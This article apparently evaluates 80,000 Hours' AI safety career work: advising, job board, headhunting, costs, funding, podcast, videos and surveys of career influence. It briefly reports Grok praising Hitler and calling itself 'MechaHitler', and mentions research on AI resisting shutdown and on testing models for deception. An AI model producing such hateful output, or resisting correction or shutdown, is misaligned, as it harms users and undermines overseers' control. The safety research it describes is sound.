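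The shortage of advisers explains part of this. 80,000 Hours had four advisers in late 2025 and expected them to hold roughly 300 calls in total in the first quarter of 2026. Koehler (2026) wrote, while advertising for another adviser, that each one holds 10 to 12 calls a week. When a reader asked why the organisation had only 50 staff after fifteen years, she replied that it had probably been too slow to hire. The engineer therefore can't infer much about her prospects from a rejection, since the same application might have got her a call in 2021.

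An applicant accepted for advising chooses an adviser, sends some further information and has a video call. They compare problems and careers, and the adviser may suggest vacancies or introduce the applicant to researchers and hiring managers. Sometimes the adviser stays in touch. Zac Kenton, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says such introductions played a big part in getting him an internship at MILA, an AI research institute in Montreal. 80,000 Hours chose to publish this example of how a call can help, so it doesn't show how often calls do.

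The broader figures are favourable but weak evidence. In 2024, advisees rated the usefulness of their calls at an average of 6.03 out of 7. 80,000 Hours also reports that 95 percent of them would recommend the service and that 76 percent said they had changed their plans to something with a higher impact. People who change their plans may not go on to change jobs. Advisees also judged for themselves what counted as higher impact, and the adviser may have influenced their judgement.

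Advisers have begun offering calls to people who haven't applied but could contribute to AI safety soon. Anyone who doesn't get a call can use an experimental AI adviser that reads CVs and suggests jobs, with no application needed.

### The job board

The job board is also open to everyone, but 80,000 Hours selects the vacancies rather than the people. It published 5,498 vacancies in 2024, about 22 per working day. Staff regularly check the recruitment pages of organisations they follow and take suggestions from experts and users. 80,000 Hours says they normally look at the details of a vacancy for less than a minute when they know the organisation and the kind of role. They spend longer on unfamiliar employers and sometimes consult an outside expert.

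80,000 Hours may list a vacancy because the work itself helps with a major problem or because it builds career capital, so a listed job may be mainly a chance to learn. The organization says it endorses the role and not the employer, a distinction that matters in the dispute over vacancies at AI companies.

Staff also rate the roles, and their ratings affect what she sees first. One way of sorting the board uses this formula, where age is the number of working days since the role appeared:

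$$\text{score} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{rating} + 1}{\text{age}^{1.8}}$$

Suppose one job has been on the board for ten working days and another for two. The older job is five times as old, so its rating plus one must be about 18 times as high as the newer job's (5 to the power 1.8) for the two to tie. A second setting lowers the exponent to 1.1, which reduces the factor to about 6 and keeps highly rated jobs near the top for much longer. The simplest setting puts the newest day's jobs first and uses ratings only to order some of the jobs within a day.

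Users of the 80,000 Hours job board clicked through to vacancies 961,519 times in 2024. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who got a job, volunteer project or grant that year after finding it on the board. It thinks its records may miss up to two-thirds of these placements, because people report late or not at all, so the total could be as high as 426.

For its half-year update, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations that might hire from its job board. It learned of about 181 placements it hadn't previously recorded. These may not all have happened in 2025, so they can't be compared with the 142 to show growth. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 20.8 percent of top candidates. Median satisfaction with the board was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024.

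These answers are better evidence than clicks, because employers have seen the applicants. A fifth of top candidates is a large share for one website. But half the organisations gave no usable figure, and those that find the job board most helpful may have been more willing to give one. Some top candidates might also have applied without the board, especially if they already followed the employer.

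The employers also received more weak candidates from the board than in 2024, which lowered average quality. Average quality can fall even while the number of strong applicants rises. For example, an employer that went from 10 good applicants among 50 to 12 among 100 would have two more people worth hiring but twice as many applications to read.

Some employers already get many applicants. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a forum post by someone who had applied for about 25 jobs at organisations close to effective altruism, reports that every vacancy drew hundreds of candidates and one drew more than 1,200. Replaceability matters a great deal for such jobs, and if an engineer gets one, her counterfactual impact also includes whatever the runner-up does instead. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, another forum discussion, one participant argues that a field can need more people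 while its organisations are unable to take them on. The field would then be short of managers and training, and more applicants would help little.

### Headhunting

80,000 Hours headhunts for employers. A hiring manager describes the person they need, and 80,000 Hours searches its database and sends back a list of names. The manager decides whom to contact and whom to hire. In its review, 80,000 Hours said that it did not pitch the job to candidates or help to assess them. An engineer could get a message about a job she never applied for, if the database includes her and describes her well enough.

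80,000 Hours ran an earlier version from 2018 to January 2021. It stopped partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and restarted in 2023 because there were more AI safety jobs to fill and it knew more candidates. In its review, 80,000 Hours counted 491 searches since the restart and 24 placements they had helped bring about, or about one for every 20 searches. However, more than half of the searches were in 2025, so many had had little time to lead to a hire.

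The evidence of counterfactual impact is stronger here than for the job board. In 15 cases from 2025, the employer hired someone who had not applied by another route and was not already under consideration. 80,000 Hours concludes that these roles would probably have stayed empty, but the evidence shows only that the employers would probably have missed these particular candidates, and they might have found others a month later.

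Staff at 80,000 Hours once spent two to five hours on each search for candidates to suggest to an employer. Using a language model cut the human work to as little as five minutes, and the organization doubled its quarterly record to 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025. By the end of the year, it had decided that a few excellent lists for the most important employers were worth more than many good ones, so it moved staff time back to searches in which a person refines the AI's suggestions.

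The newest figures, from 2026, also concern headhunting. In an August job advert for the headhunting team, De Santis (2026) reported 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter, from a database of more than 16,000 candidates. The service had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. As of early September, 80,000 Hours had published no comparable update on advising or the job board, as the latest entry in its *Organisational reviews* covered the second half of 2025.

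One of these adverts, 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead* (2026), estimates a one-in-six chance that the eventual hire is on the list. About half of the people employers hired had never been in the database, and the share was nearly two-thirds for the highest-priority searches. If the one-in-six and one-half estimates cover the same searches, another third of hires were in the database but not on the list. 80,000 Hours says it can miss such people because it knows too little about their experience or interests.

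One in six is not a success rate either, since the employer may already have had that candidate's application. If all 187 searches had ended in a hire, one in six would mean about 31 people from a single quarter, but 80,000 Hours reports only about 40 placements since 2025. Part of the gap exists because some searches are too recent to have produced a hire and others never will. The rest may be people the employer would have hired without the list.

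### What a placement costs

80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million in 2024, more than three times as much as in 2020. The table compares that spending and the job board's activity with the board's placements that year. It first uses the 142 placements that 80,000 Hours knows about, then assumes there were three times as many.

| Job board, 2024 | 142 placements | 426 placements |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per placement | 6,771 | 2,257 |
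| Vacancies per placement | 39 | 13 |
| 80,000 Hours' total spending per placement | $73,000 | $24,000 |

None of these ratios gives the cost of moving one person into AI safety. A click costs 80,000 Hours almost nothing, and one user may click on fifty vacancies before applying for any. The spending in the last row paid for all of the organisation's work, including advising, headhunting, marketing and the podcast, but the placements are only those from the job board. If the engineer found work through an adviser's introduction, her job would not be counted, which makes the cost per placement look too high.

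Other omissions make the figure look too low. The 142 placements include jobs in global health and animal welfare as well as AI, and some of the people would have found the same vacancy elsewhere. Suppose that half of the 426 possible placements were in AI safety and that a fifth of those people would otherwise have worked on something else. The board would then have moved about 43 people into AI safety, at roughly $240,000 each. Both fractions are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

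A year's spending is also hard to compare with that year's placements, because the two largely involve different people. Someone who took a job in 2024 may have first read the website in 2018, and a student who read it in 2024 may not start work in the field until 2030.

### Who pays

Donors pay for all of this. *Our donors* reports that 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million. 80,000 Hours publishes ranges rather than exact sums, but even at the top of their ranges, the anonymous donor and the named donors other than Coefficient Giving gave less than £11 million in total. Unless smaller and unnamed donors gave a great deal, Coefficient Giving has provided well over half of the money.

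Tallinn gave between £100,000 and £400,000 in total, as did Bankman-Fried before 2017. Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, gave a further £50,000 to £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. 80,000 Hours says it has never accepted corporate donations in exchange for promotion. Coefficient Giving also employs some of the people 80,000 Hours has advised, and as the main funder of AI safety it helps pay for jobs elsewhere in the field. It may therefore have paid for both the engineer's career advice and her new salary.

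## What part do the podcast and the videos play?

Donors also pay for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, a series of long interviews, and for AI in Context, a YouTube channel with films about the risks of AI. Both reach people who would never apply for advising. By the end of 2025, people had spent more time watching the channel's first film than they had spent listening to the podcast from 2020 to 2024. 80,000 Hours does not know how many of those viewers went on to do anything about AI.

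### How the podcast works

Rob Wiblin, an economist who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, started the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2017 out of what he calls laziness. He was already interviewing experts for articles, and posting the recordings was less work than writing the articles. Keiran Harris joined as producer about 14 episodes later. After four years, they explained their methods in an episode of the podcast.

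The podcast team made the interviews long on purpose. Harris said many experts repeat the same hour of material on every show, so by the third hour they have to say something new. He sometimes cut 10 to 14 hours of recording down to two, and he moved the most engaging part to the start. Play Podcasts' catalogue page for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* listed 338 episodes by June 2026, with a median length of 2 hours 20 minutes.

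Guests from AI companies include Nick Joseph of Anthropic and Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind. Guests from safety and policy groups include Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and Sneha Revanur of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws. Wiblin was wary of inviting people in office. He thought politicians were too practised at evasion, and he preferred to wait until senior officials had resigned or retired and could speak freely.

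The show now has four hosts: Wiblin, Luisa Rodriguez, Zershaaneh Qureshi and Tom Reed. Rodriguez was MacAskill's chief of staff, and Qureshi was a water industry consultant before she turned to AI. 80,000 Hours said in its March 2026 half-year update that new hires, including two hosts, would bring the podcast team to ten. By August it had renamed the group the studio team, and they had begun to make much shorter episodes, such as a 21-minute summary of a 303-page document about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

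### From many causes to AI

The first episode was about AI policy, but the second, two weeks later, was about statistics and the public understanding of science. For years the show covered pandemics, criminal justice, mental health and much else. In the 2021 conversation, Wiblin thought listeners might be surprised by how little of it concerned AI. Harris said careful planning should let them avoid the mistake of waking up one day to ask, "Were 80% of our episodes in the last year on AI?"

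In late 2025, Michelle Hutchinson, who had become director of the podcast that year, wrote for 80,000 Hours that she expected about 80 percent of episodes to focus on AI for the foreseeable future. The team has kept to this, judging by the titles in 80,000 Hours' episode list. From 31 March to 6 August 2026, 16 of the 20 episodes were about AI, counting an interview on how AI affects career advice. The others included a four-hour compilation on global health.

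The show's description changed too. It used to offer conversations about "the world's most pressing problems and what you can do to solve them". By September 2025 the subject was AI and "what you can do to safeguard humanity's future". The 2026 version offers "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else" and no longer refers to what listeners can do, although the show's web page still mentions using a career to solve problems.

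In 2021, Harris and Wiblin gave good reasons for the podcast to cover a variety of topics. A broad show attracts people with other interests, who may then hear about AI. It also demonstrates a way of thinking that listeners can apply to any problem, which is useful if 80,000 Hours turns out to be wrong about its priorities. Wiblin also said that a narrow show would become repetitive.

Listeners made much the same points in reply to Hutchinson. One had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since the change. Another, Matt, thought it had become a niche show for people who already believed AI was very important, and he could not imagine anyone taking up AI work because of it. He expected the greatest benefit to come from reaching powerful people who knew little about AI, but thought they would never start listening.

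Wiblin answered that YouTube works differently from audio apps. An interview that goes over familiar arguments may bore subscribers, but YouTube can recommend it to people new to the show, and it can persuade them. He also thought a less interesting show could be more influential if it gave useful material to people already persuaded by something else. Still, he agreed that the show had shifted too far, and had himself begun to worry that it was narrow and repetitive. He said he would look for a wider range of topics and more unexpected guests.

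### Episodes from 2017 and 2026

80,000 Hours' *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), the first episode of its podcast, lasts only 55 minutes. Brundage was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he studied the social effects of new technologies. The episode accompanied a written guide to careers in AI policy and strategy, and its notes gave interested listeners a next step by inviting them to apply for personal coaching to work on AI strategy.

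In an episode recorded in January 2026 and released that March, Wiblin talked for just over three hours with Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience about whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Experts had long been reassured that this would take tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that is hard to learn from reading. The show's notes cite a test of this kind of skill in which AI models scored 45 percent and leading virologists scored 22 percent, even in their own specialities. Moulange was most worried about attackers with some training, because AI help is more dangerous when given to them than to amateurs.

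A listener would also learn about five defences: limiting access to the most dangerous tools, training AI systems to refuse, watching for outbreaks and tracing their source, developing broad vaccines and antivirals, and screening every order for synthetic DNA. Wiblin argued for a while that the situation was hopeless. The chapter on how listeners can help comes near the end and lasts about seven minutes, or 4 percent of the episode.

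In an interview released in early 2026, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued that developers should train AI only to defer to its human operators and accept correction, with no moral values of its own. He hoped that a system with no other goals would have no reason to resist being switched off. Almost nobody had tested the idea in practice, so he asked interested researchers to contact him. Most listeners could not do this, but Wiblin had said in 2021 that donor funding let the show spend half an hour on advice that might be relevant to six people.

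### The podcast's audience

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours gave these figures:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews on the main feed | 24 | 29 | 33 | 31 | 45 |
| Estimated listening hours, all feeds | 128,881 | 195,902 | 275,194 | 306,205 | 374,880 |
| Subscribers to the main feed | 32,369 | 41,190 | 60,738 | 78,445 | 99,416 |

Listening time almost tripled, mainly because the show gained subscribers. Listening time per subscriber was about four hours in both 2020 and 2024, less than the length of two typical episodes. Many subscribers must therefore listen rarely or not at all, while a smaller group listens a lot.

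The team began to prioritize video in late 2024. YouTube's share of the time people spent on the podcast rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in June 2025. Total time that June was about 2.3 times the highest monthly figure before March 2025. Time spent outside YouTube was below that earlier record, so almost all of the growth was on YouTube.

80,000 Hours suspects that this growth matters less than it appears to, because YouTube viewers may be less engaged than other listeners. Someone who subscribes to a podcast and finishes a three-hour interview has probably chosen it, whereas a YouTube viewer may have clicked on whatever came next. But regular listeners are more likely to have heard the arguments before, so an hour could influence a new viewer more. We can't tell from total hours which effect is larger.

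In August 2026 the studio team advertised for someone to take on projects that "currently fall between the cracks", including evaluating the impact of episodes (De Santis, 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*). De Santis also writes that the team often hears from listeners in government and at leading AI companies who find the interviews useful for their work. This feedback is encouraging, but people who found an episode useless would seldom write to say so.

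### AI in Context

80,000 Hours launched the video channel AI in Context on 9 July 2025 with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people, leading to either human extinction or an extreme concentration of power. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents the channel, and Chana Messinger runs the video programme.

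According to the launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the film should convey that AI far beyond human ability is plausible, might come soon, might determine much of what happens in the coming decades, and is not on track to go well. The team began with a story because they thought strangers would watch one before having any reason to trust the channel. A commenter had the opposite intuition, that specific predictions require more trust than an argument that sets out its assumptions and alternatives.

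The two sides were discussing different things. A story can hold people's attention even if they don't trust it, but it does little to help them decide whether to believe it. Matt Reardon, another critic, complained that the film made no argument. Some YouTube viewers found it too speculative or alarmist, or thought it assumed too much about what language models can do, although 97.3 percent of those who rated it gave it a like.

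The second film, released on 2 October 2025, had firmer material than the first. It covers the day in July 2025 when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some viewers thought the film was too soft on Musk, and others thought it was too hard on him. Reardon preferred it to the first film. The team then turned to a film about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

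Each of the first two films took nine to eleven weeks, much of it on the script. For every film, 80,000 Hours also makes dozens of thumbnails, the small pictures people see before they click, and compares them after release in tests that last about six hours. Luck and fashion may matter as much as this work. A BBC film on the same scenario was also unusually successful. Hank Green, a well-known science YouTuber, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice, but Messinger could see no clear effect on its views.

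### What the films cost and what they changed

The *AI 2027* film had almost two million views after a week and more than three million after a month. The figures in the first five rows below come from a retrospective Messinger published on 24 December 2025. The last two rows use her range of guesses about the value of an hour of viewing.

| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
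| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per equivalent hour of reading, if viewing is worth 1/3 as much | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost per equivalent hour of reading, if viewing is worth 1/300 as much | $33 | $117 |

Staff time is the least certain part of the costs. Messinger estimated 450 hours for the first film and assumed the same for the second without asking her colleagues again. Her rounded totals give about $0.42 an hour for the second film, not $0.39. These details matter little compared with the hundredfold difference between the last two rows. Messinger thinks an hour of viewing is worth less than an hour on the website because viewers are less likely to belong to the target audience and watch more passively. However, fewer of them would otherwise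 have come across 80,000 Hours.

She maintains that the films compare well with other programmes even at 1/300, but her post does not give those programmes' costs. A commenter on the 2025 review divided all of 80,000 Hours' spending in 2024 by all the hours people spent on its content and got $18 an hour. That spending also paid for advising and the job board, so an hour on the website or podcast cost less than that. By this rough standard, the films are cheap if viewing is worth a third as much as reading, but expensive if it is worth 1/300 as much.

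*How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, an outside comparison of several channels, also adjusts viewing time for quality before dividing it by cost. This is sensible, but the quality scores depend on someone's judgment, and YouTube's data can't show whether a viewer understood a video, believed it or changed jobs.

No figures exist on how either film affected viewers' careers. Messinger writes that her team lacks good data on who watches and whether watching changes what they do. When a reader who works on animal charities asked what the films were meant to achieve, Messinger acknowledged that the team had no final measure of success and so did not know how much impact it was having. She hoped to settle on a measure within a quarter or two.

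The team was also unsure what to ask of viewers. The first film directs them to 80,000 Hours' website, and a commenter who followed the links found that three of the top five jobs listed were at companies trying to build AGI. He guessed that 1 percent of viewers might consider changing careers. That would now be 89,000 people, more than nine times the number who applied for advising in 2024. Another viewer felt dread and a sense that "there's nothing I can do", and asked for practical steps in later films.

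### Journalism or advocacy?

80,000 Hours says openly that it wants its videos to cause career changes, raise the status of certain ideas and motivate people to act. Hutchinson hopes the podcast will guide where listeners work and what they decide in their current jobs. Reporters can have a cause and still do honest work, so these goals don't settle whether the podcast and videos are journalism. The amount of control guests have is a more serious problem.

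Wiblin and Harris said in 2021 that guests could read the questions in advance and reject any they disliked, then read the transcript afterwards and remove any answer. Most newspapers would refuse such terms, because the audience cannot tell what is missing. Wiblin called the result "a very softball interview".

Wiblin defended letting guests delete remarks later on the grounds that people who fear a gaffe say very little. With that option, they will risk making a remark, and often they decide that it was fine after all. He also argued that trained speakers can evade hostile questions, so a confrontation may produce less information than a friendly conversation. He accepted that powerful people sometimes deserve harder questions, though he thought his method might get more even out of a president.

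This defence works well for an interview with a virologist or a philosopher, whose main task is to explain difficult work, but it is much weaker for someone from a frontier AI company. The most valuable thing such a guest could reveal is something their employer would want removed, and the guest has a strong reason to remove it. If the 2021 terms still apply, those interviews present the guest's considered case, and listeners will need to look elsewhere for what the company would prefer to keep quiet.

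Wiblin does disagree with guests on air. He usually objects once, lets the guest answer and leaves the audience to judge, because in his experience a second round only repeats the first. He knows that some listeners take his silence for agreement. Wiblin interviewed Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed, and later recalled that one of his guest's ideas about blockchains had sounded "daft" at the time. He had been reluctant to dismiss it because he thought Bankman-Fried knew far more about the technology.

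Some of the newer episodes are closer to ordinary journalism. In April 2026 the show examined a widely quoted statistic that 95 percent of companies' AI pilot projects fail, and 80,000 Hours called it "100% wrong". That month Wiblin also reviewed three criticisms of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or for decisions to kill without human involvement, and he found all three mediocre. Both episodes are opinion journalism, and both conclusions suit the publisher, because the statistic had supported the view that AI is overhyped and 80,000 Hours advertises jobs at Anthropic. That doesn't make Wiblin wrong, and in the episode defending Anthropic he also called for regulating AI companies as strictly as banks.

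The guests disagree with one another, mostly about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Harms thinks the usual ways of building advanced AI will probably end in human extinction, while Shah's episode, released in June, covers where he differs from "doomers". Toby Ord has questioned whether AI will keep improving by using ever more computing power. One of Hutchinson's readers wanted guests who doubt that today's language models lead to AGI at all, and suggested the AI researchers François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. None of the three appears in the episode list from late February to early August 2026.

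Debates would be one way to test the show's assumptions. Wiblin said in 2021 that he had never held one, partly out of "cowardice", since it is awkward to keep disagreeing with a guest in front of a large audience. In 2025, Hutchinson listed debates among the formats the team might try.

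## How many people work on AI safety because of this advice?

Nobody knows how many people work on AI safety because of effective altruist career advice. The evidence fits anything from a few dozen people to a few hundred, because nobody has compared people who got the advice with similar people who did not. The best data come from two surveys in which Coefficient Giving asked people in the field what had shaped their careers. About a fifth of those who answered in 2023 named 80,000 Hours, but some of them would have gone into the same work without it.

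### The size of the field

A September 2025 count found the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The researcher who made the count had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022. The total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, though part of the rise may come from a more complete list.

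The researcher found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website. Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical safety staff, not 10, and that many academics work on safety without belonging to any safety organisation. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff should be counted. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A figure of 1,100 is probably somewhat low, but good enough for rough arithmetic.

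### The surveys of 2020 and 2023

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran its first survey in late 2020 to find out which efforts to build the movement had worked. It invited 242 people whom its staff or advisers expected to have especially valuable careers, and 217 replied. As a guideline, advisers were to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field. Respondents received $200 for completing the survey, which took about three hours. Many worked or planned to work on AI, while others worked in biosecurity or on building the effective altruism community.

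Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to list whatever had raised their expected positive impact above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds, and then to choose the four most important items. At this stage it gave them no list of organisations and asked them not to limit themselves to effective altruism. The 867 answers included "my mom" and "inherent altruism", and slightly under half clearly involved effective altruist ideas or people.

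Later in the questionnaire, respondents rated 34 named organisations, writers and discussion groups. Open Philanthropy came 13th or 15th, depending on the measure, when people had to name influences themselves, and first or second when they saw its name. The unprompted answers deserve more trust because seeing the names changed people's answers, although people who know that a movement's funder is surveying them will already have the movement in mind.

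In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose lists 80,000 Hours among seven influences that scored highly on several measures. The others are the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that rich people should give much more to the poor. Before the survey, the funder had thought that a few efforts might matter more than a hundred times as much as the rest. But the highest-scoring of the 34 influences scored only about 40 times as high as the lowest, and none received more than a tenth of the total points.

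The 2023 survey was similar and had 329 respondents. They included employees of AI companies, staff at organisations for AI research, policy and capacity building (work that brings people into a field and trains them), and promising people early in their careers. These were some of the most common answers to the unprompted question about the top four influences on their careers:

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
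|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| An effective altruism conference (EA Global or EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, is now one of the team's largest grantees, but it only started in 2021. A survey of established people will miss recent programmes. Rose thinks most of the influences recorded in the 2020 survey dated from 2015 to 2018.

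### From 66 mentions to careers changed

Suppose first that the 329 people were a random sample of everyone in the field. The standard error of a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{329}} \approx 0.022$$

The 95 percent confidence interval around 20 percent runs from roughly 16 to 24 percent. In a sample of this size, that range corresponds to between 52 and 80 people naming 80,000 Hours.

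A more important limitation is that the sample wasn't random. In 2020 the funder surveyed people whom it or its advisers knew. Someone who had moved over from a computer security firm and never met an effective altruist was unlikely to be included, so the survey probably overstates the movement's share of the field. Rose also calls it mainly a collection of success stories. It leaves out people who considered AI safety but were put off by the movement.

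Coefficient Giving was also assessing its own grants. It could see who gave each answer in 2020, and some of the advisers who chose respondents worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Even without lying, a researcher who hopes for another grant may remember the funder's programmes more favourably.

People's memories of what influenced them can be unreliable even when no funder is involved. People tell their careers as stories, and a book or a conversation fits into a story more easily than ten years of drifting towards a subject. Respondents to the 2020 survey were told not to worry about counterfactuals while listing influences, as later questions would cover them. None of the four measures that Open Philanthropy used to rank influences uses the answers to those questions.

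Most careers have several causes. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours before university while searching online for career advice. She then read a book by MacAskill, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, argued about AI safety with friends she made there, and did two research fellowships, the first because someone in the group told her to apply. If every step was necessary, each organisation involved can truthfully say that her career would have been different without it. If the Oxford group alone would have been enough, 80,000 Hours made no difference to her career. She could list the same four influences in either case, so the list wouldn't show which of them made a difference.

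For this reason, the 60 percent figure may be more useful to Coefficient Giving than the figure for any one programme. It funds university groups, conferences and 80,000 Hours, so it can ask what would have happened without any of them. It then doesn't have to divide credit among its grantees, though it still has to account for people who would have entered the field anyway.

The next table shows how much depends on those people. Its last column applies the survey's shares to a field of 1,100 people. This is only an illustration, because the survey also covered work outside AI.

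| Share of the 66 who would have done the same work anyway | Careers changed among the 66 | As a share of all 329 | In a field of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 20% | 220 |
| A quarter | 50 | 15% | 165 |
| Half | 33 | 10% | 110 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If half would have done the same work anyway, the advice accounts for about 85 to 135 people in a field of 1,100, allowing for sampling error. But the true share is unknown, and the estimates across the table's rows range from 0 to 220. Surveying another thousand people with the same question would narrow the first range but not the second.

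Results from one training course hint at which row is right. Of the people who took a large online course in AI alignment (the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals their developers intend) in 2022, 123 later worked on AI safety more or less full-time. Eighteen were already doing so when the course began. The organisers compared participants' career plans from 2022 with their survey answers from 2024, and estimated that 20 of the other 105 would not have been in the field without the course. They credited the course with helping the remaining 85 contribute sooner or more effectively. The organisers were still judging their own programme, but plans written down in advance are better evidence than memories. If the same proportion held for 80,000 Hours, it would have changed about 13 of the 66 careers, or roughly 40 in a field of 1,100.

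The proportion could easily be higher for 80,000 Hours. Someone who signs up for a technical AI alignment course has usually decided to take the subject seriously, whereas someone looking for general career advice may never have thought about it. The survey may also miss some of 80,000 Hours' effect. For example, a student who names her university group might have joined it because of an 80,000 Hours article or been persuaded by an organiser who had read one.

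The advice would still be useful even if the bottom row of the table were right. Someone who entered AI safety in 2023 instead of 2026 because of the advice has worked in it for three extra years, and someone who would have entered anyway may have found a better job.

### Two surveys with higher figures

In the 2024 EA Survey, an open survey of effective altruists, 59 percent of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved. *EA Survey 2022* reports 58 percent, and the figure for 2014 and 2015 was about 20 percent. These results are good evidence that 80,000 Hours has become a much more common route into the movement, but poor evidence of how many people work on AI safety because of it. The question was about involvement in effective altruism, and many effective altruists give to global health or work on animal welfare.

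The 59 percent also isn't directly comparable with the 20 percent from Coefficient Giving's survey. Respondents to the EA Survey could choose any number of items from a list, and those who chose any picked 3.7 on average. Nearly a fifth of respondents had also reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the figure to 53 percent, but this may overcorrect, because people whom 80,000 Hours had influenced were more likely to hear about the survey from it.

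80,000 Hours played a smaller role in introducing people to effective altruism. When people were asked where they first heard of it, 80,000 Hours accounted for 16 percent of answers and personal contacts for 18 percent. The researchers also classified about 1,200 descriptions of how people first heard of the movement, and found no outreach by effective altruists in 45 percent of them. For example, a friend had mentioned it or a newspaper had covered it.

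In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its users which organisation, person or book connected with effective altruism had most influenced their careers, and 61 percent named 80,000 Hours, while 7 percent named the Centre for Effective Altruism. However, 80,000 Hours had found these respondents through its newsletter, podcast, website and advertisements, and by emailing everyone it had advised and people its staff had recorded as successes. Team leaders also wrote personally to some of those they had helped. The survey shows that many users value 80,000 Hours above similar organisations, but not how many of them work in AI safety or what those people would have done without it.

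### What trainees report

No survey from 2025 or 2026 covers how a representative group of AI safety workers entered the field. The nearest evidence comes from training programmes. MATS reported what its scholars might have done in the winter of 2023–24 if they had not joined the fellowship. Research on AI alignment without a mentor was mentioned by 24 percent, and working at a technology company that does not work on alignment by 21 percent. Scholars could give several answers, and the question covered only one winter, a small part of a career.

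In a later MATS alumni survey, one respondent wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, after attending the fellowship in early 2023. But he had been preparing for a career in AI safety since his first week at university in 2015, when someone handed him *Superintelligence*. So the fellowship may well have led to Apollo's creation without being the reason Hobbhahn works in AI safety.

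MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and that their accounts of how much MATS had helped are subjective. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* similarly criticises a MATS alumni survey in which fewer than half replied. MATS had combined people who said it "possibly" made the difference with those who said it "probably" did, and had no comparison group. The essay adds that Chris Clay, who collected more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, publicly asked for someone to work out how many of those people would have entered the field anyway, but its writer knew of nobody who had tried.

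### Other reasons to enter AI safety

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have had many other reasons to take an interest in AI. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, left Google and began warning the public about AI. He and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Students could learn about these warnings from the news without ever having heard of effective altruism.

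ChatGPT could explain the arrival of many later policy staff, but not of the early technical researchers. In the 2025 count, technical AI safety began growing quickly around 2020, well before ChatGPT, while growth in policy and other non-technical work sped up around 2023. Respondents to the 2020 survey had first heard of effective altruist ideas in 2015 on average.

The subject's popularity in computer science could also explain much of the recent demand for training. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. It quotes Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, calling safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. She says academic departments have no shortage of students. A computer science student who wants to work on safety can now learn about it from her own professors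 much more easily than in 2016.

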